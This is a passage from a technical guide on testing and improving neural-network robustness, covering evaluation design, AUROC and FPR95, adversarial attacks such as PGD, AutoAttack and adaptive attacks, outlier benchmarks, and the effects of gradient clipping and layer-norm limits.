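The developer must also decide which part of the system will meet each requirement. Training can improve a network's ability to flag deep water from far enough away. Stopping after a flag could be a fixed rule outside the network, and staying off the roads in a storm is a decision about operations. Better training is therefore evidence only that the system meets the requirements that depend on the network. Even for those requirements, a figure such as 99% means little unless it is based on enough test scenes (see *Weighing the costs and judging the evidence*).

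### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for robustness, but its wording is general. Article 15 applies to high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring and credit scoring, as well as safety components in some regulated products. These systems must achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Their instructions for use must state how accurate they are and by what measure.

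For robustness, the article requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Possible means include backup and fail-safe plans. The article's cybersecurity paragraph covers deliberate attacks and requires, where appropriate, measures against adversarial examples and tampering with the training data.

Article 15 covers accuracy, fallbacks and resistance to attack, but it doesn't explicitly require a network to report uncertainty. It also sets no minimum accuracy or perturbation budget, so a developer still has to decide which inputs matter and what counts as passing.

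These duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems that count as high-risk because of their use, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Even then, Article 15 would not apply directly to a robotaxi, because the Act leaves road vehicles to the EU's separate vehicle-approval rules. When EU lawmakers write new vehicle-approval rules for AI safety components, they must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account.

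## Testing robustness by experiment

A specification such as the one for floods sets numerical targets for a network. The developer should write down the whole test before training anything, because someone who chooses the test after seeing the results can usually find one that the network passes.

### What to fix before training

The experiment starts with a baseline, which is the same network trained in the ordinary way on the same data. Without a baseline, fewer errors on unusual photos could be due to either the new training method or a larger network. Both networks also need to be tested on ordinary data, because a defence that lowers confidence on unfamiliar items such as gloves may also lower accuracy on familiar ones such as coats.

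The developer then keeps some families of outliers out of both training and tuning (choosing settings such as the learning rate). If a developer tries twenty settings and keeps the one that does best on gloves, the score on gloves is a poor guide to performance on scarves. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier avoided this problem by tuning their detection methods on ordinary data only.

Pretraining can expose a network to the test's "unseen" classes without anyone noticing. ImageNet-OOD tests networks trained on ImageNet's usual 1,000 classes, using outlier photos from the larger ImageNet-21k collection. *ICONIC-444* (2026) points out that designers frequently pretrain modern networks on ImageNet-21k, so the networks may have already seen those classes.

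Detection methods need separate scores for near and far outliers, and two groups may be too few. For a transformer trained on CIFAR-100, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found eight methods statistically tied for best on far outliers. When they separated a middle group from the far outliers, one method led on that group and two others led on the remaining far images.

Finally, the plan needs several random seeds, which are numbers that fix the random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. If two runs of the same recipe often differ by 3 points, a 2-point gain over the baseline in a single run of each network can't show that a defence helps. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier trained their main networks with five seeds each.

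### Scoring outliers

Suppose the clothing classifier sees 20 garments and five other images, and gives these confidences:

| Input | Confidence (%) |
|---|---|
| 20 garments | 99, 99, 98, 98, 97, 97, 96, 95, 94, 93, 92, 91, 90, 88, 85, 82, 78, 74, 66, 42 |
| 5 outliers | Glove 89, scarf 76, umbrella 60, teapot 50, random noise 35 |

Mean confidence is 62% on the outliers and 88% on the garments. Both figures matter because halving every confidence would lower the outliers' mean to 31% but also halve the garments' mean, making the two groups no easier to tell apart.

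AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a score separates the groups. It is the probability that a randomly chosen outlier gets a higher outlier score than a randomly chosen ordinary input. Here the outlier score is 100% minus the confidence. The 5 outliers and 20 garments form 100 pairs. The noise scores higher than all 20 garments, the teapot and the umbrella each score higher than 19, the scarf higher than 17 and the glove higher than 13. The outlier therefore has the higher score in 88 of the 100 pairs, so AUROC is 0.88. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. A value below 0.5 means that the outliers usually get lower outlier scores than the ordinary inputs.

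FPR95 is the share of outliers accepted as ordinary when the threshold accepts 95% of ordinary inputs. Accepting 19 of the 20 garments requires a threshold of 66%. Two of the five outliers, the glove and the scarf, also pass it, so FPR95 is 40%. AUROC can still be 0.88 because it takes every possible threshold into account, including many that nobody would use.

Five outliers are far too few for a reliable test. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) show in *Fi-ImageNet-1k* that the standard error of FPR95 is at most 1/(2√n) for n outliers. This bound is 22 percentage points for five images and just under 2 points for the 655 in their own collection. It covers only the chance involved in choosing outliers, and variation between training runs adds further error.

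Measuring robust accuracy requires an attack as well as a set of inputs. Suppose the classifier labels 18 of the 20 garments correctly, for an ordinary accuracy of 90%. An attack then searches for changes to each photo within the perturbation budget and makes the network mislabel 11 of those 18. Seven of the 20 remain correct, so robust accuracy is 35%.

### Searching for the worst case

The usual search is projected gradient descent (PGD). For a budget on the largest change to any single number, it works as follows:

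1. Start from the original input, or from a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the input gradient of the loss.
3. Move every number in the input by a small step in whichever direction raises the loss.
4. If a number has moved further than the budget allows, put it back at the limit. This is the projection. Pixels must also stay within their valid range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4. If the network's answer is wrong at any point, count the input as a failure.

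In symbols, with α for the step size and δ for the change so far, steps 3 and 4 are

δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇ₓL), −ε, ε)

ESIEE's flower measured 0.5, −1.0, 2.0 and 1.5, and its input gradient was negative for all but the third measurement. With a budget of 0.1 and a step size of 0.04, two steps lead to 0.42, −1.08, 2.08 and 1.42. A third full step would exceed the budget, so the projection limits it to 0.4, −1.1, 2.1 and 1.4. A single step of 0.1 ends at the same place because the signs of the gradient don't change along the way in such a small network. In a large network, units switch on and off as the input moves and the gradient changes direction, so many small steps usually find failures that one large step misses.

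The most common budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which lets each colour value change by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Developers can also use PGD during training (see *Training on worst-case perturbations*).

A search of this kind gives only an upper limit on true robustness, because the failures PGD finds are real but it can miss others. In the invented example, PGD found no failure for seven of the 20 garment photos. It may have missed failures among those seven, so true robust accuracy on the 20 photos is 35% or lower. A lower limit requires a proof, which yields certified accuracy (see *Proving bounds on a network's behaviour*).

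### AutoAttack

The result of a PGD test depends heavily on settings such as the number of steps. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) describes how Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack to reduce this problem, and how many models that had seemed reliable then scored much lower. AutoAttack combines four attacks and leaves the user no settings to choose:

- APGD-CE is a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size and raises the cross-entropy loss.
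- APGD-DLR does the same with a loss based on the gaps between logits, which still gives a usable gradient when confidence is close to 100%.
- FAB looks for the smallest change that switches the answer.
- Square Attack uses no gradients and tries random changes to square patches of the image.

An input counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Suppose the first attack fails on seven of 20 garment photos, and a second attack succeeds on three of those seven. Robust accuracy then falls from 35% to 20%, even if the second attack succeeds on fewer of the 20 photos than the first.

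Shortened versions of AutoAttack give slightly higher accuracies. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out the FAB attack, tested on a quarter of the images, and estimated that its accuracies were about 0.5% above the official ones for the same models.

The same attacks work on outlier detectors. In *RODEO* (2025), a detector built to resist attack had an average AUROC of 0.874 on CIFAR-10 when not under attack. AUROC fell to 0.856 under an attack with no access to the network's gradients, 0.702 under PGD with 1,000 steps, and 0.693 under AutoAttack. This order is reassuring because attacks with more information should do more damage.

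### Adaptive attacks

AutoAttack tests every defence in the same way, so it can miss a weakness specific to one of them. An adaptive attack is designed to find failures in a particular defence, using full knowledge of that defence.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* distinguishes three levels of attacker knowledge. A zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know that a defence exists. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the kind of defence and how the developer trained it, but not its weights, and so trains a similar network and attacks that instead. A perfect-knowledge attacker also has the weights. The paper tests ten methods of detecting adversarial examples. Six were much less effective than their designers believed, even against a strong zero-knowledge attack, and all ten failed against attacks tailored to them. Attacks that used the most obvious loss function often made a defence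 look far stronger than it was.

#### Signs of a misleading result

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, list five signs that a defence is masking its gradients:

| Sign | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| One-step attacks succeed more often than iterative ones | Many small steps should do at least as well, so the iterative search is probably stuck |
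| Attacks without gradients do better than attacks with them | Extra information shouldn't make an attack worse |
| Some inputs survive an attack with an unlimited budget | The attack could replace a coat with a photo of a sandal, so it should always succeed |
| Random sampling finds failures where gradient attacks find none | A guided search should beat guessing |
| A larger budget does not raise the success rate | It includes every change that the smaller budget allowed |

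Masking can also happen by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) attacked classifiers that read marks on ballots. Some were so confident that numerical rounding turned their gradients into exact zeros. On another classifier, the attack's success rate did not rise steadily as the budget increased. One well-known defence masked its gradients in much the same way (see *Distilling one network into another*).

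Passing all five checks is still weak evidence, and Athalye and colleagues say that the signs may not cover every case. A more direct check is to run the attack on a network known to have failures. The tester replaces the network's last layer and retrains it so that every test input has another input within the budget that is classified differently. An attack that can't find these planted failures is too weak to test the real network.

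#### Defences that adaptive attacks overturned

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences that the machine learning conference ICLR accepted for 2018. The designers claimed that all nine could resist an attacker who could see the network's weights, but did not prove it. Seven of the defences relied on making the network's gradients unusable. The researchers broke six of those seven completely and the other partly.

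They designed each attack around what made the defence's gradient hard to use. Some defences included a step with no useful gradient, such as converting pixel values into coarse levels. The attack ran this step normally but used a smooth approximation to compute the gradient. Other defences changed the input at random, so the attack averaged the gradient over many random draws. Others used a very long chain of computation, which made gradients vanish or explode, and the attack avoided this by searching over different variables.

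On their own, the six broken defences kept between 0% and 9% accuracy. Adversarial training, one of the two defences that did not mask gradients, kept 47% on CIFAR-10, and the researchers could not disprove its claims. Published defences have continued to fail. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) counted over thirty that later analysis had shown to be ineffective by March 2025. They also had AI agents attack real defence code, and the best agent succeeded 21% of the time. That figure is probably out of date, because AI models have improved a lot since then.

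A more recent case shows how far AutoAttack can be off. The defence, called "ensemble everything everywhere", combines predictions from several layers of a network and from noisy copies of the image at several resolutions. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, strengthened their attack a step at a time at a budget of 8/255:

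| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| The same, designed on a copy that simply averages the predictions | 32.6% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5% |
| The same, with more steps, more draws and another loss | 11.3% |

None of these tricks was new. The defence's designers had pointed out that attacks on it produced changes that looked like the target class, which is common in robust networks, but this did not guarantee robustness. The test with planted failures would have indicated a problem, because the original attack code passed it only 60% of the time.

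The attackers' first version also had a bug, which allowed changes up to ten times larger than the budget. In the corrected version, they saved the altered images to disk and had a separate program check them against the original defence. Anyone who claims to have broken a defence should do the same. The test used only 100 images, so the results could be off by a few percentage points, but that is too little to explain the fall from 62% to 11%.

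*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024; published at NeurIPS 2025) re-examined a different family of defences, diffusion-based purification, which uses an image-generating model to clean each input before classification. Earlier tests had computed the gradients wrongly and tried only one random cleaning of each altered image. A real attacker can submit the same image repeatedly. If the cleaning works nine times in ten, it works ten times in a row only 35% of the time.

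*TARO* (2026) repeated a DiffBreak attack that spreads smooth changes across the image, and two standard purification defences fell to 0.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The attack is designed to make changes that look natural to people and is not a standard bounded attack, so the result is not comparable with those at 8/255. *TARO*'s new purification method held up much better, but that result comes from the method's own designers, and independent attackers have overturned many such results.

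### Shared benchmarks

Shared benchmarks let developers compare methods on the same data. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark for outlier detection, supports 40 methods on several pairs of ordinary and outlier datasets, including the full 1,000 classes of ImageNet. It reports AUROC and FPR95 for near and far outliers. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier note, however, that it predates several of the detectors they tested.

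RobustBench ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Its main CIFAR-10 list, which uses a perturbation budget of 8/255, has 98 models published between 2018 and 2024, according to *VanillaBench* (2026). The list also records each model's ordinary accuracy and whether its training used extra data.

A high rank on that list is evidence of robustness only for one dataset, one kind of change and one set of attacks. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes a broader benchmark, MultiRobustBench, which tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths each. The models' worst-case accuracy across all attacks and strengths was lower than random guessing would achieve.

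#### Outlier sets that contain ordinary classes

Many popular outlier sets for ImageNet contain objects from ImageNet's own classes. Some categories overlap, as when a set includes "hayfield" although "hay" is one of the 1,000 classes. Other images happen to include an ImageNet object, such as an airplane in a photo of the sky. In some widely used sets, more than half of the images contain objects from ImageNet classes, according to *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026).

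*In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) shows that this fault often penalises detectors for recognising these objects correctly. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 images labelled as outliers for the clothing classifier actually show garments. A detector that rejects all 700 true outliers and accepts 95% of the garments would get an FPR95 of 28.5%, when the right figure is zero.

Bitterwolf and colleagues released NINCO, a hand-checked set of 5,879 images. Rozumnyi and colleagues compared it with other sets, using one strong classifier and, for each set, the best of 21 detectors. FPR95 ranged from 1.2% to 48.2% across 11 unchecked sets. It was 12.2% on a pool of cleaned samples from the same 11 sets, and 16.9% on NINCO. These results are better than can be expected in real use, where nobody can use the answers to pick the best detector.

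The ordinary data have the opposite fault, since they include some outliers. Rozumnyi and colleagues reviewed 2,597 images from ImageNet's validation set that an earlier check had not assigned to any class. They confirmed that 655 showed something outside the 1,000 classes, such as a Denison barb (a small freshwater fish) labelled "electric ray". Used as a new outlier set, these images gave an FPR95 of 65.0%. That figure is probably too pessimistic for everyday outliers, because the people who built ImageNet had already accepted every one of these images.

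The choice of outlier set can affect measured performance more than the choice of detection method. *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026) reports that the same detector on the same ImageNet network had an AUROC of 0.73 on the outlier set SSB-hard and 0.96 on iNaturalist.

### A test on apple leaves

Outside the standard benchmarks, even the division of outliers into near and far can fail. Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, trained a network to sort photos of apple leaves into four diseases and "healthy", with 15,675 images in all. The test outliers were photos of flowers, meant to be near, and of cars and textures, meant to be far.

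| Training method | Accuracy on leaves | AUROC, cars | AUROC, flowers | FPR95, cars | FPR95, flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 93.4% | 0.48 | 0.42 | 100% | 100% |
| Five separate yes-or-no outputs | 94.2% | 0.75 | 0.79 | 90% | 75% |
| Outlier exposure | 93.6% | 0.87 | 0.83 | 55% | 85% |
| Energy fine-tuning | 92.3% | 0.94 | 0.95 | 31% | 21% |
| Extra "outlier" class | 94.4% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0% | 0.1% |

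The last three methods also trained on 1,600 photos of unrelated objects (see *Training on outliers to lower false confidence*). With most methods, cars were about as hard to reject as flowers, although cars look much less like leaves than flowers do. Textures were usually the easiest to reject, so a developer who tested only on textures would have overestimated how well a method rejects cars.

The two measures also rank the methods differently on flowers. Outlier exposure has the higher AUROC, but it accepts 85% of the flowers at the 95% threshold, compared with 75% for the five separate outputs.

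For the ordinary network on flowers, the paper's table gives an AUROC of 0.415, while its text gives 0.58 for what appears to be the same test. The two figures add up to about 1, as they would if one calculation had reversed the score. Either way, the network did little better than chance. Shah sets aside the near-perfect result of the extra class because that method trains on labelled outliers. This is a weak reason to exclude it, since outlier exposure and energy fine-tuning used the same 1,600 photos as known outliers.

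Training was less stable than the original papers had suggested. "Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure" recommends training from scratch, but training from scratch did not converge reliably on about 10,000 images, and Shah had to start from an already trained classifier. When the learning rate was too high, the network drifted towards giving every class equal probability, even on images of leaves. Another method, WOODS, which learns from an unlabelled mixture of leaves and outliers, at first lost 20% of its validation accuracy. It recovered after Shah cut one of its learning rates from 0.1 to 0.001, loosened a limit on false alarms and capped a penalty that had kept growing. Shah tried only a few settings for each method and reports no repeat runs with other seeds, so small differences between the methods may be due to chance.

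## Clipping gradients during training

Gradient clipping is one of the simplest changes a developer can make to training. Whenever the weight gradient is longer than a chosen threshold, the training program shortens it to that threshold and keeps its direction. Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2020), in *Can Gradient Clipping Mitigate Label Noise?*, write this for a gradient g and a threshold τ as

clip(g) = g if ‖g‖ ≤ τ, and τg / ‖g‖ otherwise

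Here ‖g‖ is the length of g, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The gradient (3, 4) has length 5, so clipping it at 1 gives (0.6, 0.8).

Clipping mainly keeps training stable and can also speed it up, but neither purpose has much to do with unusual inputs. Recurrent networks apply the same weights repeatedly along a sequence, which can produce enormous gradients, and a single enormous step can undo thousands of useful ones. *Why Gradient Clipping Accelerates Training* proves that, under a certain condition on the loss, gradient descent can converge arbitrarily faster with clipping than with a fixed step size.

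### Clipping the average or clipping each example

Clipping usually applies to the average gradient of a batch. The alternative is to clip each example's gradient before averaging, which can produce very different results.

Suppose a network has one weight and a batch has 100 examples. For 99 of them the gradient is +0.5, and for the last one it is −50. The average is (49.5 − 50) / 100 = −0.005. Its magnitude is far below a clipping threshold of 1, so clipping the average changes nothing, even though one example has cancelled out the other 99. Clipping each example's gradient to a magnitude of at most 1 before averaging turns the −50 into −1, and the average becomes (49.5 − 1) / 100 = +0.485.

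| Gradient of the odd example | Average, no clipping | Average clipped at 1 | Each example clipped at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | −0.005 | −0.005 | +0.485 |
| −500 | −4.505 | −1 | +0.485 |

Clipping the average gradient limits how far the weights move in one step. In the second row, this shortens the step, but the odd example still determines its direction. Clipping each example's gradient instead limits how much any one example contributes to the step.

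Per-example clipping takes more computation because the program needs the length of every example's gradient, not just the sum of the gradients. Nobile and Grohs (2026), in *Robust and Fast Training via Per-Sample Clipping*, argue that recent shortcuts for computing those lengths make it practical. They study gradients whose variance may be infinite, in which case a plain average is an unreliable estimate. They prove that if the gradients are clipped before averaging, the expected squared error of the estimate shrinks steadily as the batch grows. Their clipping threshold rises with an example's position in the batch.

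In one experiment, Nobile and Grohs minimised a simple quadratic function with ten variables while adding noise that occasionally took huge values. Heavier noise greatly slowed the methods that clipped or normalised the batch's average gradient, but per-example clipping performed about equally well at all three noise levels. They also report that per-example clipping beat both ordinary training and batch clipping for an image classifier on CIFAR-100, even after accounting for the extra computing time. These results are evidence about how well training runs, not about how the trained network handles unusual inputs.

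### Outlying training examples and outlying inputs

Gradient clipping limits how much outlying training examples can change the weights. Because it applies only during training, it doesn't by itself limit how strongly the finished network responds to an outlying input.

Clipping doesn't keep the weights small either. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a threshold of 1, a plain gradient step can move the weights by at most 0.1, but the 450,000 updates of the ImageNet run described earlier could add up to a distance of 45,000. The theorem of Hein and colleagues about confidence far from the data still applies to a ReLU classifier trained with clipping.

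Per-example clipping may help indirectly by limiting the effect of errors in the training data. Suppose someone typed a storm's central pressure as 90 hectopascals instead of 990. Without clipping, that error could distort the forecaster's answers for every low-pressure storm. But clipping would also reduce the influence of a real record-breaking storm, the example most important for the forecaster to learn from, because the length of a gradient doesn't show whether an example is wrong or just rare.

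No study found so far tests clipping alone on OOD inputs like those in the clothing or storm examples. The closest is *GradientStabilizer* (2025), which proposes a different way to control gradient length. It added random noise to 5% of the inputs in a set of weather measurements and compared the forecasting errors of networks trained with the proposed method and with several clipping methods. The proposed method matched or beat the others at every noise level, and two adaptive forms of clipping were competitive. It is unclear from the caption whether the noise was in the training data or the test data, and only noise in the test data would test the networks on unusual inputs. The comparison is also mostly between clipping methods, so it provides little evidence of how much clipping itself contributes.

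### Clipping in adversarial training

There is better evidence on adversarial examples, but it comes from networks that already had another defence. Mo, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers*, used adversarial training on convolutional networks and on vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process the patches together. All the networks had first learned to classify ordinary ImageNet photos. The clipping threshold was 1, the perturbation budget was 8/255, and the test of robust accuracy was AutoAttack. The CIFAR-10 results were:

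| Network | Ordinary accuracy, clipped | Ordinary accuracy, unclipped | Robust accuracy, clipped | Robust accuracy, unclipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B (transformer) | 85.5% | 10.0% | 48.3% | 10.0% |
| DeiT-S (transformer) | 84.1% | 10.0% | 47.3% | 10.0% |
| Swin-B (transformer) | 83.8% | 82.4% | 45.3% | 44.9% |
| ResNet50 (convolutional) | 83.1% | 82.5% | 49.2% | 49.0% |
| WRN-50-2 (convolutional) | 86.0% | 86.1% | 51.1% | 51.3% |

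Clipping produced the rise from 10% to 48% for ViT-B by letting the training succeed, and the adversarial training then provided the robustness. Without clipping, the network's ordinary accuracy was 10%, which is no better than guessing among ten classes, so it had not learned to classify anything, attacked or not. Mo and colleagues plotted the gradients and found that they exploded at the start of training.

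The other three networks trained successfully without clipping, and adding it made almost no difference. Swin-B improved by 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 1 point on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Mo and colleagues call this improvement notable, but they report no error bars, so differences of that size could be due to chance.

In *ZeroGrad*, Golgooni, Saberi and colleagues (2021) studied a form of adversarial training that saves compute by finding each altered image in one step instead of many. This form is prone to "catastrophic overfitting", in which accuracy under a stronger attack collapses within a single epoch while accuracy under the one-step attack used in training keeps rising. They noticed that the weights made an unusually large jump in the same epoch. They tried clipping because capping the weight updates should prevent the collapse if the jump causes it.

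They tried three thresholds on CIFAR-10, with three random seeds each, and measured robust accuracy under PGD with 50 steps at 8/255:

| Clipping threshold | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 46.7% ± 0.3 | 35.1% ± 0.0 | 35.2% |
| 0.06 | 69.0% ± 0.6 | 45.5% ± 0.2 | 45.7% |
| 0.10 | 78.2% ± 2.1 | 31.1% ± 22.0 | 48.5% |

The two lower thresholds gave stable results, but they slowed learning so much that ordinary accuracy was much lower. At a threshold of 0.10, the best run was the most robust, but training was unstable and some runs collapsed. The average and spread would be consistent with two runs between 44% and 49% and one near zero. A developer who trained only one model this way might have gotten a good run and reported 48.5%.

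A simpler remedy, using a smaller step in the one-step search without clipping, looks better than even the middle threshold. In the same paper, it gave 45.1% robust accuracy and 84.3% ordinary accuracy. Clipping at 0.06 gave about the same robust accuracy, but ordinary accuracy was 15 points lower. Golgooni and colleagues present these as initial results and suggest that a more complex form of clipping might do better.

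### Clipping and wrong labels

Menon and colleagues found that ordinary clipping is not enough to deal with wrong training labels. It might be expected to help if it limits the influence of outlying training examples, because a coat labelled "sandal" produces a large gradient once the network has learned what coats look like.

Menon and colleagues show that, for a linear classifier trained on one example at a time, clipping has the same effect as changing the loss so that it becomes a straight line once an example is wrong by more than a certain amount. A straight line rises more slowly than a curve that bends upwards, but it still rises without limit. A mislabelled example therefore keeps contributing a gradient of the maximum size that clipping allows, however implausible its label is. They also prove that, for some datasets with two classes that a line could separate perfectly, randomly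 flipping labels can leave the best linear classifier under a closely related loss no better than guessing.

They add that real data may be kinder than this worst case, and that with larger batches clipping no longer amounts to a simple change of loss. They therefore also trained deep networks with deliberately corrupted labels. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on correctly labelled test images was:

| Training labels corrupted | Ordinary training | Batch average clipped at 0.1 | Modified loss |
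|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.4% | 88.3% | 91.6% |
| 20% | 72.4% | 68.7% | 88.6% |
| 40% | 61.4% | 56.7% | 83.6% |
| 60% | 40.6% | 44.2% | 72.2% |

Clipping lowered accuracy except at the highest level of corruption. On CIFAR-100 it reduced accuracy from 66.6% to 28.8% even with no corrupted labels, which suggests that a threshold of 0.1 was too low for that task. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to clipping, because Menon and colleagues tuned their modified loss on noisy validation data but report only one threshold for clipping. A better threshold would probably have prevented some of the drop in accuracy, but it is less likely that it would have closed a gap of 27 points.

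The modified loss from Menon and colleagues instead clips the slope of cross-entropy with respect to p, the probability the network gives the labelled class. That slope is −1/p, and the loss caps its size at a constant, which was 2 in the CIFAR-10 runs. The softmax is unchanged. If p is 1%, the gradient at the labelled class's logit has a size of 1 − p = 0.99 under ordinary cross-entropy, but only 2p(1 − p), or about 0.02, under the modified loss with a cap of 2. Labels to which the network gives very low probability therefore have little effect on training.

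This is useful if absurd labels are usually wrong, but it is risky for marginal inputs. Early in training, a model may also give a probability of 1% to the correct label for a sandal with straps up to the knee. The experiments used random label errors on balanced collections of photos, so they don't show how the method treats rare but correctly labelled examples.

Later work on wrong labels has mostly followed Menon and colleagues in clipping something other than the weight gradient. For example, *Mitigating Memorization of Noisy Labels by Clipping the Model Prediction* (2022) limits the norm of the logit vector. It reports that this resists wrong labels better than gradient clipping, and that the two can be combined.

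### Private training and rare groups

Per-example clipping is a standard part of differentially private training, which limits how much any single record can influence the finished network. The training program clips each example's gradient, sums the clipped gradients, and adds random noise in proportion to the clipping threshold. This is meant to keep anyone who examines the network from reliably telling whether a particular record was in the training data.

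Clipping each example's gradient can interfere with learning from rare examples. Suppose 95 examples in a batch come from a common group and each has a gradient of +0.2, while five come from a rare group and each has a gradient of −6. The unclipped average is (19 − 30) / 100 = −0.11, so the step helps the rare group. If each gradient is clipped to a magnitude of at most 1, the average becomes (19 − 5) / 100 = +0.14, so the step helps the common group and hurts the rare one.

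The noise makes this worse. If its standard deviation on the summed gradient equals the clipping threshold, the only record storm in a batch affects that gradient no more than the noise does. A network that learned a great deal from that one storm would also let someone infer that the storm was in its training data, which the method is designed to prevent.

The size of the accuracy loss in practice depends on the threshold, the noise and how different the rare group is, so this arithmetic can't replace a measurement. A developer who uses private training should measure accuracy on each rare group separately, because an average over all the test data could hide a large drop. The privacy guarantee covers the addition or removal of a training record, not a change to the input of the finished network, so it doesn't guarantee robustness to unusual inputs.

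### Penalising input gradients

People often confuse clipping with methods that act on the input gradient. A penalty on input gradients adds a term to the loss, for example

loss + λ‖∇ₓL‖²

where ∇ₓL is the input gradient and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Training then favours weights for which small changes to a training input have little effect on the loss.

ESIEE's flower shows why this could help. The absolute values of the four numbers in its input gradient add up to 0.483, so shifting every measurement by 0.1 in the harmful direction should raise the loss by about 0.048. That matches the fall in confidence from 37% to 35% calculated earlier. Halving the input gradient would halve the rise in loss.

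The input-gradient penalty acts only at the training inputs, so it can lead to gradient masking, and a robustness claim based on it needs to be tested with an adaptive attack. A small input gradient also doesn't show that the model is suitably uncertain. In the two-class example with a logit gap of 0.2x − 0.4, the model is 99.995% confident at x = 52, and the gradient of the loss there is about 0.00001 if the prediction matches the label.

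A variant called GradAlign penalises changes in the direction of the input gradient around each training image, rather than the gradient's size. Golgooni and colleagues compared it with other ways to prevent catastrophic overfitting. On CIFAR-100, one-step adversarial training collapsed to 0% robust accuracy under PGD, while GradAlign reached 24.5% and training with a full ten-step search reached 26.8%. Reducing the step size in one-step training also prevented the collapse and gave 23.8%. GradAlign is slow because it computes the gradient of a gradient. Thirty epochs on CIFAR-10 took 88 minutes, compared with 23 for plain one-step training and 124 for the ten-step search.

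### Limiting the norms of layers

The spectral norm of a layer is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a change in its input. ReLU never stretches a change, so in a simple chain of layers, the product of the spectral norms is an upper limit on how much the whole network can stretch one. If three layers have norms of 2, 3 and 1.5, a change of length 0.1 in the input can change the logits by at most 0.9. Keeping every norm at or below 1 lowers that limit to 0.1 and, unlike gradient clipping, constrains the finished network.

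Some papers also call this operation clipping. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, 2025) describes FastClip, which repeatedly finds the direction that a layer stretches most and reduces the stretch in that direction alone. Several earlier methods divided all the layer's weights by the same number. If the limit is 1 and a layer stretches one direction by 4 and another by 1, dividing by 4 leaves stretches of 1 and 0.25, while FastClip leaves both at 1. FastClip therefore brings the layer within the limit with less damage to what it has learned.

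Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny limited the norms in ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, to 1 and tested it on CIFAR-10 with PGD and with an attack by Carlini and Wagner:

| Network | No attack | PGD, 50 steps | Carlini and Wagner's attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.8% | 22.2% | 13.9% |
| Norms limited, with batch normalisation | 95.3% | 24.5% | 24.3% |
| Norms limited, without batch normalisation | 92.1% | 41.4% | 56.3% |

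Batch normalisation divides each feature by its spread within a batch, which can undo a limit on the sensitivity of the layer before it. If the limited layer produces a feature with a spread of 0.1, batch normalisation multiplies that feature by 10. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny found that the norm of the batch normalisation grew as the limit on the preceding layer became stricter. A developer who checks only the layers with an explicit limit would greatly underestimate the whole network's sensitivity.

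Removing batch normalisation gave a much larger gain, but the comparison has no network that lacks both batch normalisation and the limit, so it doesn't separate the effects of the two changes. The attack also seems to have been mild, since undefended CIFAR-10 networks usually fall to about 0% accuracy under PGD at 8/255, and this one kept 22%. Removing batch normalisation isn't always possible either, as a more complex network called DLA couldn't be trained without it.

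Limiting the norms slows the growth of confidence on far outliers but doesn't stop it. The logit gap of 0.2x − 0.4 rises by only 0.2 per unit of x, well within a limit of 1, yet the network is still almost certain of its answer at x = 52. The limit is more useful for small changes to an input, where it can help prove that the answer stays the same (see *Proving bounds on a network's behaviour*).

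## Distilling one network into another

A developer can train a network on another network's answers instead of a dataset's labels. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues introduced this technique, called distillation, in 2015 to compress a large network (the teacher) into a smaller one (the student). Attempts to make networks robust through distillation alone have failed, but a student can learn some robustness from a teacher that is already robust.

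A teacher's probabilities contain more information than a label. Suppose a photo of a coat gets logits of 8 for coat, 5 for pullover and 2 for dress, and the other seven garments are negligible. Softmax turns these into 95%, 4.7% and 0.2%, which show that this coat looks more like a pullover than a dress, as well as that it is a coat. Probabilities as small as 4.7% and 0.2% have little influence on the student's training, so distillation usually softens the distribution by dividing every logit by a temperature T before the softmax, as temperature scaling does. At a temperature of 5, the three probabilities become 54%, 30% and 16%. The student trains on these "soft labels" at the same temperature, and normally runs at a temperature of 1 afterwards.

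Temperature scaling leaves the weights of a finished network unchanged, whereas distillation applies the temperature during training, so the weights adapt to it. The best-known defence based on distillation failed because of this difference.

### Defensive distillation

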